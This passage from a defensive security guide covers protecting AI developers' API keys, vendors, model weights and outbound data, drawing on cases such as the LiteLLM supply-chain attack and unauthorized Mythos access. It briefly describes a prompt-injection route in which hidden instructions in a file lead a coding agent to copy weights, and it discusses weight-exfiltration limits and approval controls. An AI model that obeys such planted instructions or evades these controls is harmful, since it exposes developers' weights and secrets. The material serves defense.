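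Keys without an owner last longest because nobody feels entitled to cancel them. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group, quoted in Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4*, put staff turnover in the technology industry at about 20 percent a year. At that rate, about half of the developers who can read a key today will have left within three years, and they may still have a copy. If nobody claims a key, the company can switch it off for an hour during the working day and see what stops working. New keys should have a named owner and an expiry date.

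#### Keys in the hands of coding agents

Coding agents often need keys. Many connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the setup guides for popular tools tell users to write the key into a settings file. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when found. The rule *OC-CFG-005* in the checker agent-sh flags keys written into OpenCode's settings and recommends storing them in environment variables, which the program reads when it runs. This keeps the keys out of shared code, but other programs on the same computer, including the agent, may still be able to read them.

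Agents may also leak keys into the code they write. GitGuardian reports that 3.2 percent of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5 percent of all commits. The 3.2 percent figure is doubtful because it is higher than the rate in the worst month of GitGuardian's data, which was 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working alone.

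Attackers can target the agent directly. The OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that flaws in Claude Code, since fixed, let a malicious repository steal a developer's API keys. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how researchers recovered API keys and passwords from models' encrypted reasoning in public logs. An agent that has read a key may therefore leak it in places people don't usually think to scan.

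In the safest arrangement, the agent never holds the key. The agent runs on a separate machine without the engineer's credentials and sends its requests to a small relay program, which adds the key and forwards only the kinds of request the task needs. The relay's key has its own spending cap, and the developer can cancel that key without interrupting the engineer's other work.

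## Limiting what vendors and connected software can reach

A developer can remove every stray access key from its own systems and still lose data through a supplier. Security keys, device checks and endpoint alarms protect the developer's own logins and computers. An intruder in a supplier's systems never meets those login checks and leaves no records for the developer's security team to search. Sometimes the supplier's software runs inside the developer's network, or its token opens the developer's accounts. The developer then has records, but the intruder's activity looks much like the approved program's normal behavior.

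Verizon's 2025 breach report, which covers November 2023 to October 2024, found a third party involved in 30 percent of breaches, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly, including break-ins through flaws in a vendor's software as well as break-ins at the vendor. All four cases below happened after the period the report covers.

A developer can control how much each vendor can reach, but it can't prevent breaches at the vendors themselves. If it has 200 vendors and each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 98 percent.

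### A vendor that holds data: Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to record how people used the website where its API customers manage their accounts. Mixpanel discovered a text-message phishing campaign on November 8, 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident* (2025). According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned the next day that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset.

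The dataset may have included names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account IDs. It contained no passwords, API keys, payment details or chats. In December OpenAI clarified that the theft had also affected ChatGPT users who had sent help-center tickets or logged in to the API site. Neither company published a count of the people affected. The loss was small, but a phisher who knows a customer's name and organization ID can write a convincing message, and OpenAI warned customers to expect this.

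Mixpanel told OpenAI about the theft and, on November 25, sent it the dataset, 16 days after discovering the intrusion. Until then, OpenAI probably couldn't tell exactly which customers to warn.

Sending less data would have limited the loss most reliably. An analytics tool needs to know that the same person has returned, but it doesn't need to know who that person is. The developer can replace each account ID before sending it:

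vendor's ID = HMAC(secret key, account ID)

HMAC is a standard function that turns its input into a fixed-length string that nobody can calculate without the key, which the developer keeps. The same customer always gets the same string, so the statistics still work. An ordinary hash, which scrambles the email address without a key, would be weaker because a thief could hash a list of known addresses and look for matches.

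Phishing-resistant login at Mixpanel might also have stopped the attack, but Mixpanel's customers could only ask the company to adopt it. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, expanded its security reviews of other vendors and raised its security requirements for all vendors.

### A poisoned software package: LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source library of ready-made code that connects applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that it is downloaded 97 million times a month. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.

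LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. They describe roughly this sequence:

1. Attackers planted malicious code in Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's build system had no fixed version of Trivy, so it ran the malicious one.
3. Every build step shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could read them.
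4. The attackers used the credentials to publish the two poisoned versions.

The malware searched each computer that ran it for cloud keys, database passwords and server logins. It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) claims that FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. It also says that the owner's account closed a public warning on GitHub and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, which suggests that the attackers controlled the account. PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. If downloads were spread evenly over time, about 90,000 downloads of LiteLLM took place in that period, although many would have been of an older version. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*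 (2026) says the attack reached more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines, but an AI system generated that summary.

One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim. Using court filings and the hackers' claims, The Next Web listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

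AI developers worried more about what Mercor knew of their methods, such as how they select and label training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Neither company has confirmed losing such information.

Mercor could have avoided the malware by fixing the version of LiteLLM it installed, or by waiting a day before updating. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a packaged copy of the whole program) fixes the version of every component, and customers who ran it were not affected. Companies that had never chosen LiteLLM were still at risk if another tool, such as an agent framework, installed it.

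The attack passed from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor before it could reach Mercor's customers. Those customers could not have pinned software versions on Mercor's computers, but they could have limited the damage by giving Mercor only the instructions it needed for each batch of work and requiring it to delete finished projects.

Attackers have also hit AI developers directly. The poisoned Axios and TanStack libraries reached OpenAI in March and May 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused its Mac certificate after the Axios attack, and no malware signed with its certificates after the TanStack one. In May, attackers also poisoned the Python package that Mistral offers its customers. According to LiteLLM's second *Security Update* (2026), that wave included more than 170 packages on npm, the equivalent site for JavaScript. LiteLLM escaped because it sends requests directly to Mistral's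 service instead of using the package.

### A contractor with access: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access to about 50 organizations because the model could find software flaws and write working attacks on them. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model since the day of the announcement.

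One member of the group that reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had a valid login. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices leaked in the Mercor breach. If that is right, the poisoned security scanner behind the breach also helped outsiders reach Mythos a few weeks later. The account comes from one anonymous source, backed by screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg.

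The group was able to use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, according to the source, the group also reached other unreleased Anthropic models and used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment.

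Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests that it learned of the access from outside. This is worrying because the group had used the model regularly for two weeks and reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have the model too, but he offered no evidence. He argued more convincingly that a leak was nearly inevitable because, with 40 companies involved, thousands of people probably had access.

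A permission check on every request would have limited this case. A guessed address is useless if the server first checks that the person making the request may use the model. The developer can also compare a daily list of accounts that used a restricted model with the list of approved users. Both checks need a separate login for each person at the contractor, because the developer can't tell an approved engineer from an unapproved colleague if they share one credential.

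### A connected app with stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat tool for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so that it could save new sales contacts there. Once an employee approves such a connection, Salesforce gives the app tokens that keep working without a password or a second factor.

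Mandiant, investigating for Salesloft, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that customers had granted. Google's threat researchers reported that from August 8 to 18 the attackers used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organizations might be affected.

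On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Google later found that the attackers had also used stolen tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

Attackers used a stolen Drift token to take the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases, but the same method failed at Okta because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. The hardware keys that had stopped the 2022 phishing campaign at Cloudflare didn't help this time because the attackers didn't have to log in. After the vendors alerted it on August 23, Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. It saw no suspicious use of them.

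A list of approved addresses wouldn't stop attackers working from the vendor's own servers, but narrow permissions would still help. For example, a thief could export little through a chat tool that can create new contacts but can't read old support cases.

### A procedure for vendors

The developer first lists its vendors, using finance records to find suppliers, the login system and each large service to find connected apps, and the package files in its code to find outside libraries. It then sorts them by what they can reach, because sorting by how much it pays them would put a chat tool like Drift near the bottom regardless of its access.

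| What the vendor can reach | Example | Worst likely result of a breach | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous data | Analytics with replaced IDs | Little | An ordinary contract |
| Personal or confidential data | Data-labelling firm, help-desk software | Extortion, phishing of customers, leaked research | Less data, deletion dates, fast notice |
| Standing access to accounts | Chat tool connected to customer records | Copies of everything the token can read | Central approval, narrow permissions, approved addresses |
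| Code that runs inside the company | Libraries, build tools, security scanners | Theft of every secret on the machine | Fixed versions, delayed updates, separate build steps |
| Models or weights | Contractors, cloud hosts | Misuse or theft of a model | Named users, controls equal to the developer's own |

The developer determines which data fields each vendor needs and stops sending the rest. It also sets a date for deleting old data, because a thief can take years of records as easily as last week's. This work takes little effort for new vendors but is slow for existing ones, since engineers may have to rewrite the code that sends the data.

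Next, the developer switches off the setting that lets employees connect apps themselves. A small team approves each request, grants the narrowest permission that works and sets a date to review that permission. It also disconnects apps that nobody has used for 90 days. If approval takes weeks, staff will copy data into the unapproved tool by hand, so the team needs a target of a day or two for simple requests.

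The developer then restricts where tokens work. It asks each important vendor which fixed internet addresses the vendor's software connects from, and sets its own accounts to refuse connections from any other address. Where that isn't possible, the developer can set an alarm for large exports. This would have suited the Drift thefts, because the attackers copied data in bulk.

#### Fixed versions and delayed updates

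Pinning means fixing a software version so that a build installs exactly the copy the developer chose. The strongest form records a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Attackers who take over a project can attach an old version label to a new file, but the new file will have a different hash, so the build will fail. Dholakia and Jaff are now pinning LiteLLM's build tools this way and adding a waiting period before each update.

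A waiting period of a week, or even a day, would have kept out both LiteLLM versions, which were available for 40 minutes. The delay works only if someone else installs the package and notices the problem first, so it fails against malware that stays hidden for longer. It also conflicts with the rule to patch exploited flaws within days. The developer can resolve this by delaying only routine updates and letting the security team approve urgent fixes without the wait, once it has checked that they come from the real project.

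Security tools need the same access limits as other software. Trivy, a security scanner, had access to the most valuable credentials in LiteLLM's build system. LiteLLM is moving tests, scans and publishing into separate environments and replacing its stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones. The developer can also avoid some packages, as LiteLLM did with Mistral's. But writing more of its own code introduces new flaws, so this makes sense mainly for small, simple functions.

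#### Notice and cutting a vendor off

A contract can require the vendor to report a suspected breach within, say, 24 hours, to hand over a copy of the stolen data as soon as it has one, and to tell the customer about breaches at its own suppliers. Mercor's customers would have needed that last term. Large customers can usually negotiate these terms, but small ones often can't, and their practical choice is then to send the vendor less data.

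The developer also has to practise disconnecting vendors. Once a quarter, it picks one and times how long the team takes to cancel the vendor's tokens, disable its staff's accounts and stop sending it data. The team then tries an old token to confirm that it fails, and records what stopped working. A vendor that seems too risky to disconnect, even for an hour, needs either a standby replacement or much narrower access. The team should also know which secrets have passed through each vendor's systems, because it must replace those too when it disconnects the vendor.

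### Questionnaires and certificates

Many companies rely on security questionnaires and certificates when they choose vendors, but both are weak evidence. A questionnaire records what the vendor says about itself, and vendors that answer "no" may lose the sale. Suppose 10 of 100 vendors don't require a second factor for every login, and seven of those ten say they do. Of the 97 that answer "yes", seven lack the control, so a "yes" lowers the chance that a vendor lacks it only from 10 percent to 7.2 percent.

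Certification adds a check by an outside auditor, who usually examines a sample of the controls within a scope that the vendor helps define. A certificate can also remain valid for a year or more after conditions change. ISO 27001 holders in the British evaluation admitted gaps in basic controls, which is another reason for caution.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, citing TechCrunch, reports an allegation that Delve, a company that helps others obtain security certifications, gave LiteLLM fake certification credentials. The article presents this as the cause of the breach, but LiteLLM attributes the breach to the unpinned scanner and the credentials beside it. A genuine certificate might not have revealed either problem. The allegation still matters to LiteLLM's customers because, if it is true, some of them had checked a document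 that proved nothing.

Questionnaires still help a developer identify vendors that admit a security gap, and they put claims in writing that a contract can enforce. A developer gets more from a few specific questions that require proof than from hundreds of checkboxes. It can ask the vendor to show the setting that blocks login codes sent by text message, a list of staff who can read the developer's data, a recent external penetration test and the time it took to cancel access in its last drill. Vendors can still mislead, but faking evidence takes more effort than falsely ticking a box. This advice is based on how the checks work, not on a comparison of breach rates.

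### Companies that host the weights

A developer can't send less data to the cloud companies that run its models, because they need the complete weights. It can encrypt stored copies and hold the keys, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls the server may be able to read them then. Confidential computing would reduce this risk.

In its May 2025 account of ASL-3, Anthropic set a rule much like RAND's SL3 rule for suppliers: third-party partners must have equivalent security controls. It names nine:

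- multi-factor login, access according to job role, and approval before anyone gains access to model deployments;
- review of code changes by more than one person, and checks that software and files have not changed unexpectedly;
- separation of the models from other customers' systems;
- protections against the partner's own insiders, records of who did what, and tests by hired attackers.

The list covers the main routes in the four cases above but sets no thresholds. For example, "multi-factor login" could mean a hardware key or a text code. The account also doesn't explain how Anthropic verifies its partners' controls. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard, but critics dispute whether its hosting partners meet it.

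A developer can make the requirement easier to check by asking the host for its access records. Large cloud companies sell options that make their support engineers ask for the customer's approval and that log each visit. The developer should turn these on for every account that holds weights and send the logs to its own security team. It should also control the encryption keys, so it can make stored copies unreadable if the relationship ends or the host has a breach. This will not affect copies that someone has already decrypted and taken.

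Staff at a data-center company that rents out only space, power and cooling can touch the machines but have no logins to them. Encrypted disks, locked cabinets, cameras and witnessed destruction of old drives protect against most of what an ordinary thief on that staff could do. If the company also manages the servers, the developer has to treat it as a cloud host.

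## Restricting who can reach the model weights

Rules for hosting companies cover the copies of the weights that partners hold. The developer's own staff and programs use other copies every day, and an intruder who takes over one of their accounts gets the same access. To limit the damage, the developer can keep fewer copies, let fewer people and programs read them, and require anyone who still needs direct access to get a colleague's approval first.

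### Where the copies are

During training, thousands of processors each hold part of the weights in memory. The training job regularly saves checkpoints, complete snapshots that let it restart after a crash, and a long run can leave many of them. Researchers copy checkpoints to test or modify them. When the model goes on sale, a deployment system sends the weights to every data center that serves customers.

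| Stage | Copies | People and programs that touch them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Parts in processor memory, checkpoints in storage | The training job, the engineers who run it, storage administrators |
| Research | Checkpoints on research servers, modified and compressed versions | Researchers, their test programs, debugging tools, coding agents |
| Serving | One or more copies in each data center | The deployment system, the serving program, engineers on call, the cloud host |
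| Elsewhere | Backups, copies held by partners | Backup software, partners' staff |

Compressed copies of the weights are easy to overlook. RAND notes that models still perform well with only four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size, so a thief can move it faster.

### Finding the copies and moving them to a few stores

The developer starts by finding every copy of the weights. It can search its storage for very large files in model formats and check storage bills for unexplained terabytes. For each copy, it records the owner, the purpose, a deletion date and every account that can read it. A separate RAND checklist recommends a central inventory of production models, but the inventory should also cover research copies and old checkpoints. The checklist also recommends regular backups, each of which is another copy to protect.

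Next, the developer deletes the copies nobody needs and moves the rest into a few stores that it monitors. SL2's server-only rule also covers copies that researchers make for themselves, so the developer has to prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, researchers can't make extra copies themselves, and the machines that store weights don't run less-secure software or serve other companies.

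SL2 requires at least 256-bit encryption of the weights, with the keys held in a key management system, a service that stores keys and controls who may use them. This protects the weights from a thief who steals a disk or breaks into only the storage system. It doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen an employee's account with permission to use the key, because the system will decrypt the weights for that account. The key system's access list therefore matters as much as the storage system's.

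The developer then shortens both lists. Access logs show which accounts have read the weights in the past 90 days, and the developer can immediately remove access from most of the others. The review has to cover programs, as well as administrators who can't read the weights today but could give themselves permission. RAND also counts access to code that can read the weights, and to settings that affect their security, as sensitive.

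At SL2 the whole relevant development team may keep access. RAND's SL3 benchmark sets numbers:

- up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits output;
- up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network;
- up to 20 may make copies.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people can reach them, while others thought cuts that deep were unnecessary or unworkable. Meta's public commitment is looser. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta promised to limit unreleased weights to people "whose job function requires" them, which could cover most of a research department.

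### Using weights without being able to copy them

Most people who work with a model need only its answers or behavior, not the weights file. SL3 therefore bars even authorized users from reading the weights directly and allows three other kinds of access instead.

Under the narrowest form of access, staff use only functions that the security team has checked. A serving function takes text and returns text. For fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, RAND suggests two functions that let a researcher train the model without seeing its weights. The first takes an input and returns the output of the model's last layer. The second takes gradients, which are numbers that indicate how that output should change, and passes the correction back through the model.

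These functions need careful design, because one that looks harmless can leak all the weights. If a function returns one chosen weight, a program can call it repeatedly until it has copied them all. A function that lets researchers supply their own formula for scoring the model's output is also unsafe, since someone could write a formula that reveals the weights.

The more flexible option lets researchers run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. At that rate, one account would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that a thief could use a compressed or partial copy, and so treating the model as at most a tenth of its real size, which cuts the time to about eight years.

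RAND suggests giving these quotas to only about 50 accounts, which together could take 600 gigabytes a year. But its example of a safe total is less than 1 percent of the weights a year, or under 10 gigabytes for this model. A developer that copied both figures would let its accounts exceed the safe total, so it needs a cap on all accounts together as well as on each one.

The last option is a room or network with no outside connections, where engineers can do anything with the weights but can't bring in or take out storage devices. This is expensive and hard to scale, but RAND warns that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) needs full access to the weights, so some work may have to move there until better tools exist.

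### Two-party authorization

Some tasks still need direct access, such as setting up a new data center. For these, Anthropic described the following control in May 2025:

1. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at the time of the request.
4. The system grants access for a limited period.
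5. The access ends automatically.

The design goes back at least to Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which proposed that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems. The rule would cover everything used to develop, train, host and deploy advanced models, and Anthropic argued that even small AI companies could apply it.

RAND's benchmarks overlap with this control but divide the work differently.

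| | Anthropic, 2025 | RAND SL2 | RAND SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | For each access request | For each interaction, or again after about a minute | Same as SL2 |
| Stated reason | Required | Not required | Flexible access only for people with a concrete need |
| Second person | Approves each request | Not required | Two or more approve changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, approve each full copy |
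| Expiry | Automatic, length not stated | Not required | Nobody has permanent access |
| Number of people | Not stated | The whole relevant team | 100, 50 or 20, depending on the type of access |
| Protection against copying after approval | Limits on outgoing data | Search for stray copies | Restricted interface, plus security staff's review of sensitive actions |

Anthropic's control goes well beyond SL2. It matches SL3 on expiry, and its requirement that a second person approve every request is easier to check than SL3's mixture of rules. But it's unclear from the published description whether an approved employee can read the weights directly, which SL3 forbids. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2025 that it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them. Outsiders can't tell how many there were or whether any affected the weights.

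The most detailed published description of a similar system is Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024. It covers the company's live services in general, not model weights specifically. Staff reach these services through "safe proxies", programs that accept only a fixed set of commands. Harmless commands, such as checking how busy a server is, can run without approval, but risky ones, such as reading or deleting data, need another person's approval. Staff who need broader access can request temporary membership of a privileged group. They must give a business reason and get approval, and membership typically lasts less than a day.

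OpenAI has published less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company gives only authorized staff interface access to unreleased weights, regularly reviews that access, limits its rate and monitors it. It also says that OpenAI "may" monitor and log how people receive access. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to unreleased weights and uses a tool called AccessManager to give researchers temporary access.

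### From 500 people to 20

Suppose 500 employees can read a model's weights directly. An attacker who controls any one of their accounts can start copying the weights. The developer moves 480 of these employees to interfaces that don't release the weights. The other 20 can still request direct access, but another member of the 20 has to approve each request. No single employee account is then enough to copy the weights.

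If an attacker has the same chance *p* of taking over each account in a year, and the takeovers are independent, then:

chance of getting enough accounts before = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰

chance of getting enough accounts after = 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ − 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹

With *p* at 1 percent, the chance falls from 99.3 percent to 1.7 percent. But attackers who learn who the 20 are will concentrate on them. If that raises *p* to 10 percent, the chance of taking over the accounts of at least two of the 20 in a year is 61 percent. The real danger is somewhat lower, because the attacker needs both accounts at the same time. Even so, these 20 people need the best-protected laptops and logins in the company.

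If three administrators can each change the access list alone, an attacker can get around two-person approval by compromising any one of their accounts. If each account has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker gets at least one of the three is 3 percent, which is higher than the 1.7 percent risk from the other 20 accounts. Changes to the access list and the approval system therefore need a second person's approval too.

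An attacker who has taken over one of the 20 accounts still has to:

- get past the physical key, usually by controlling the employee's laptop while the employee is using it;
- invent a reason that fits real work;
- trick a colleague into approving, or take over the colleague's account as well;
- finish before the access expires, and get terabytes past any limit on outgoing data.

No public trial has measured how many thefts such controls prevent. In 2023, Anthropic based its case for them on practice elsewhere, such as bank vaults that need two people with two keys, and review by more than one person in manufacturing, medicine and finance. Google's experience is evidence that a very large company can work this way. Google reports that staff almost never receive temporary access to its most sensitive services, because automation and safe proxies handle nearly all the work, but it doesn't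 report how many attacks the system has stopped.

The known leaks of weights don't show whether these controls work either. The weights of Meta's original Llama leaked in March 2023, after Meta had shared them with outside researchers. A second approver inside Meta can't protect a copy on someone else's computer, which is one more reason to list partners' copies in the inventory.

### Approval by habit

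People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe how this happens at companies like Google, where they worked as engineers. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing next to the desk. Before a company builds an approval system, they advise making sure people can say no, because otherwise the system has little value. They also suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent check some or all approvals.

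Specific requests can also make approval more meaningful. An approver can judge a request to "run this test on this checkpoint", but has to trust someone who asks for "administrator access for eight hours". Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend asking for approval of narrow actions wherever possible, and tying the reason for each request to a record that software can check, such as a ticket number. The system could then reject a request to copy one model's weights if the ticket is about another model.

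A developer can measure how often approvers accept improper requests by having its security team submit some without warning. If approvers accept nine out of ten, requiring a second person's approval stops only a tenth of such attempts. The usual remedy is to allow harmless actions without approval, as Google does, so that approvers receive fewer requests. This also reduces the delays that approvals cause.

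The requester and the approver may also use the same kind of laptop, and Barrett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can break into one company computer may be able to break into several, including the approver's. They propose an extra confirmation on a locked-down phone, which shows the requester what the system is about to do. This protects against an attacker who controls many laptops but not against a dishonest requester, so it works best together with a colleague's approval.

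### Emergency access

Many companies keep an emergency override, often called "breakglass", that lets engineers bypass the normal access system when a product fails and no approver is available. An attacker who can trigger the override can bypass the system too.

Google requires another person's approval for its most critical services even in an emergency, so someone has to be on call. The one exception is when a fault has locked everyone out. Google stores the keys for that case offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records everything the engineer types. Barrett and colleagues add that few people should be able to use an override, that the teams responsible should test it regularly, and that some overrides should work only from particular secured rooms.

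Restoring a model service rarely requires anyone to read the weights. An engineer can restart the servers or return to an earlier version using stored copies that the system already trusts. A developer can therefore allow those actions in an emergency while always requiring two people to read or export the weights. SL3 similarly requires that nobody can bypass the two-person rule for security code, for example with a "force" option or by opening the files directly.

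The team should review every use of the override within days. Barrett and colleagues note that repeated use for the same task often means that a safer tool is missing, and that an override people use every day stops seeming urgent.

### Automated jobs and coding agents

Training and serving programs have to read the weights at all hours, so a colleague can't approve each read. Anyone who can change such a program or its settings can use its access, so an attacker may be tempted to target a serving program instead of the 20 people in the example.

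The developer can approve a program's code instead of the running program. Most of Google's live services run only software built from code that a second person has reviewed, and Google checks this automatically before the software starts. The rule suits a serving program that changes slowly, but it suits research less well. Google exempts some early experiments because reviews would slow them down. An AI developer's experiments often need the weights, so unreviewed research code should run only in the environment that limits output.

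Each program also needs its own account with narrow permissions, as with API keys, and an account that can read the weights shouldn't be able to send data to the internet.

A coding agent running on an engineer's laptop usually has the engineer's access rights, so if the engineer gets approval to read the weights for four hours, the agent can read them too during that time. The physical key doesn't help, since the engineer has already touched it. An attacker who hides instructions in a file the agent reads might then get it to copy the weights. Running agents on the separate machines that keep API keys away from them also prevents this, as long as the developer doesn't extend an engineer's temporary access to those machines.

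Companies are also starting to use software to approve access requests. Google Cloud sells a temporary-access service that lets agents and other programs gain access rights only when a task needs them. Customers can also make a program the approver, for example to check that a request matches a valid ticket. This may be fine for routine work, but for weights it removes the second person from the approval, so an attacker who can create a ticket can get access approved. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which GPT-4 suggests which access role a person needs, and people check the request and give any further approval the role requires.

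### Confidential computing

Even after all these steps, an intruder with administrator rights on a server, or a member of a cloud host's staff, may be able to read the weights from memory while the model runs.

Confidential computing isolates part of the processor so that other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read what is inside. RAND's conditions for using it to protect weights are that the decryption key is created in the protected area and never leaves it, that the area runs only code the developer has checked and signed in advance, and that this code returns only the model's answers.

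These conditions leave several ways to steal the weights. The approved code may have a flaw that leaks them, or an attacker may get the developer to sign malicious code. Confidential computing doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere or stop distillation. In mid-2024 RAND warned that the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks on the hardware and might not be ready for everyday use.

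RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that trusted computing for AI chips was the right next step for protecting weights, although it belongs to SL4. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists it among the measures OpenAI is working on. A developer worried mainly about criminals can wait to adopt it until it has cut its access lists and set up approvals. The technology is most useful for copies on a cloud host's machines, where the developer can't control who the administrators are.

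## Capping and watching the data that leaves

An intruder who reaches a copy of the weights despite short access lists and second approvals still has to move it out of the developer's network. Weights are so large that a limit on outbound data can slow the transfer enough for someone to notice.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written by Ryan Greenblatt and published in February 2024, describes how AI developers could protect model weights by capping the data that leaves their servers. Emails and source code are small enough to slip out among ordinary traffic, but stealing weights takes a large share of a server's outgoing capacity. Greenblatt argued that a low enough cap would stop attackers from getting the weights out over the network, even if they had taken over every server that runs the model.

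### Setting up the limit

1. The developer puts the machines that hold weights on a separate network with only a few gateways to the outside.
2. Each gateway refuses every outgoing connection except those to a short list of approved destinations. This has a side benefit, according to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, because an intruder who exploits a flaw often has to download more malware to continue, and the gateway blocks the download.
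3. The gateway caps both the rate of outgoing data and the total per day or month.
4. Unusual volume raises an alert, and traffic above the cap stops automatically.

Capping only the transfer rate is not enough, because a connection limited to 1 megabit a second can carry almost 4 terabytes in a year, which is several copies of a large model. Limits on the size of single transfers are weaker still. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, records that the criminal group Play splits victims' files into chunks, and that the copying tool Rclone can do this to get around size limits. The developer also has to add up traffic across all its machines, because 10,000 servers could send out a one-terabyte model by sending only 100 megabytes each.

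The team that runs the gateways should use different accounts from the team that runs the servers, and a change to the cap should need two people, so that one stolen administrator's account isn't enough to lift it. Greenblatt suggests going further, with several independent devices that measure the same traffic and cables that physically can't carry more than a set rate, a limit that an attacker can't change remotely.

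Some large transfers are legitimate, such as sending a new model to another data center. Raising the general cap to allow them would defeat its purpose, so the developer can instead open a separate route for each transfer. Each route has a fixed destination, volume and end time, and requires the same two-person approval as other access to the weights.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to remove a model depends on three numbers:

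removal time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ permitted rate

A model with a trillion parameters (weights) stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Copying it out at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Size of the stolen copy | 1 gigabit a second | 10 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
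| 4 bits per parameter | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 1 bit per parameter | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |

Whether 9.3 days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer notices a theft and stops it, and noticing can take much longer than stopping. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained contractors' misuse of Mythos within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but their route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took weights, so a traffic alarm would have had no large transfer to detect. In a weight theft, an alarm might alert the developer sooner than the tip did.

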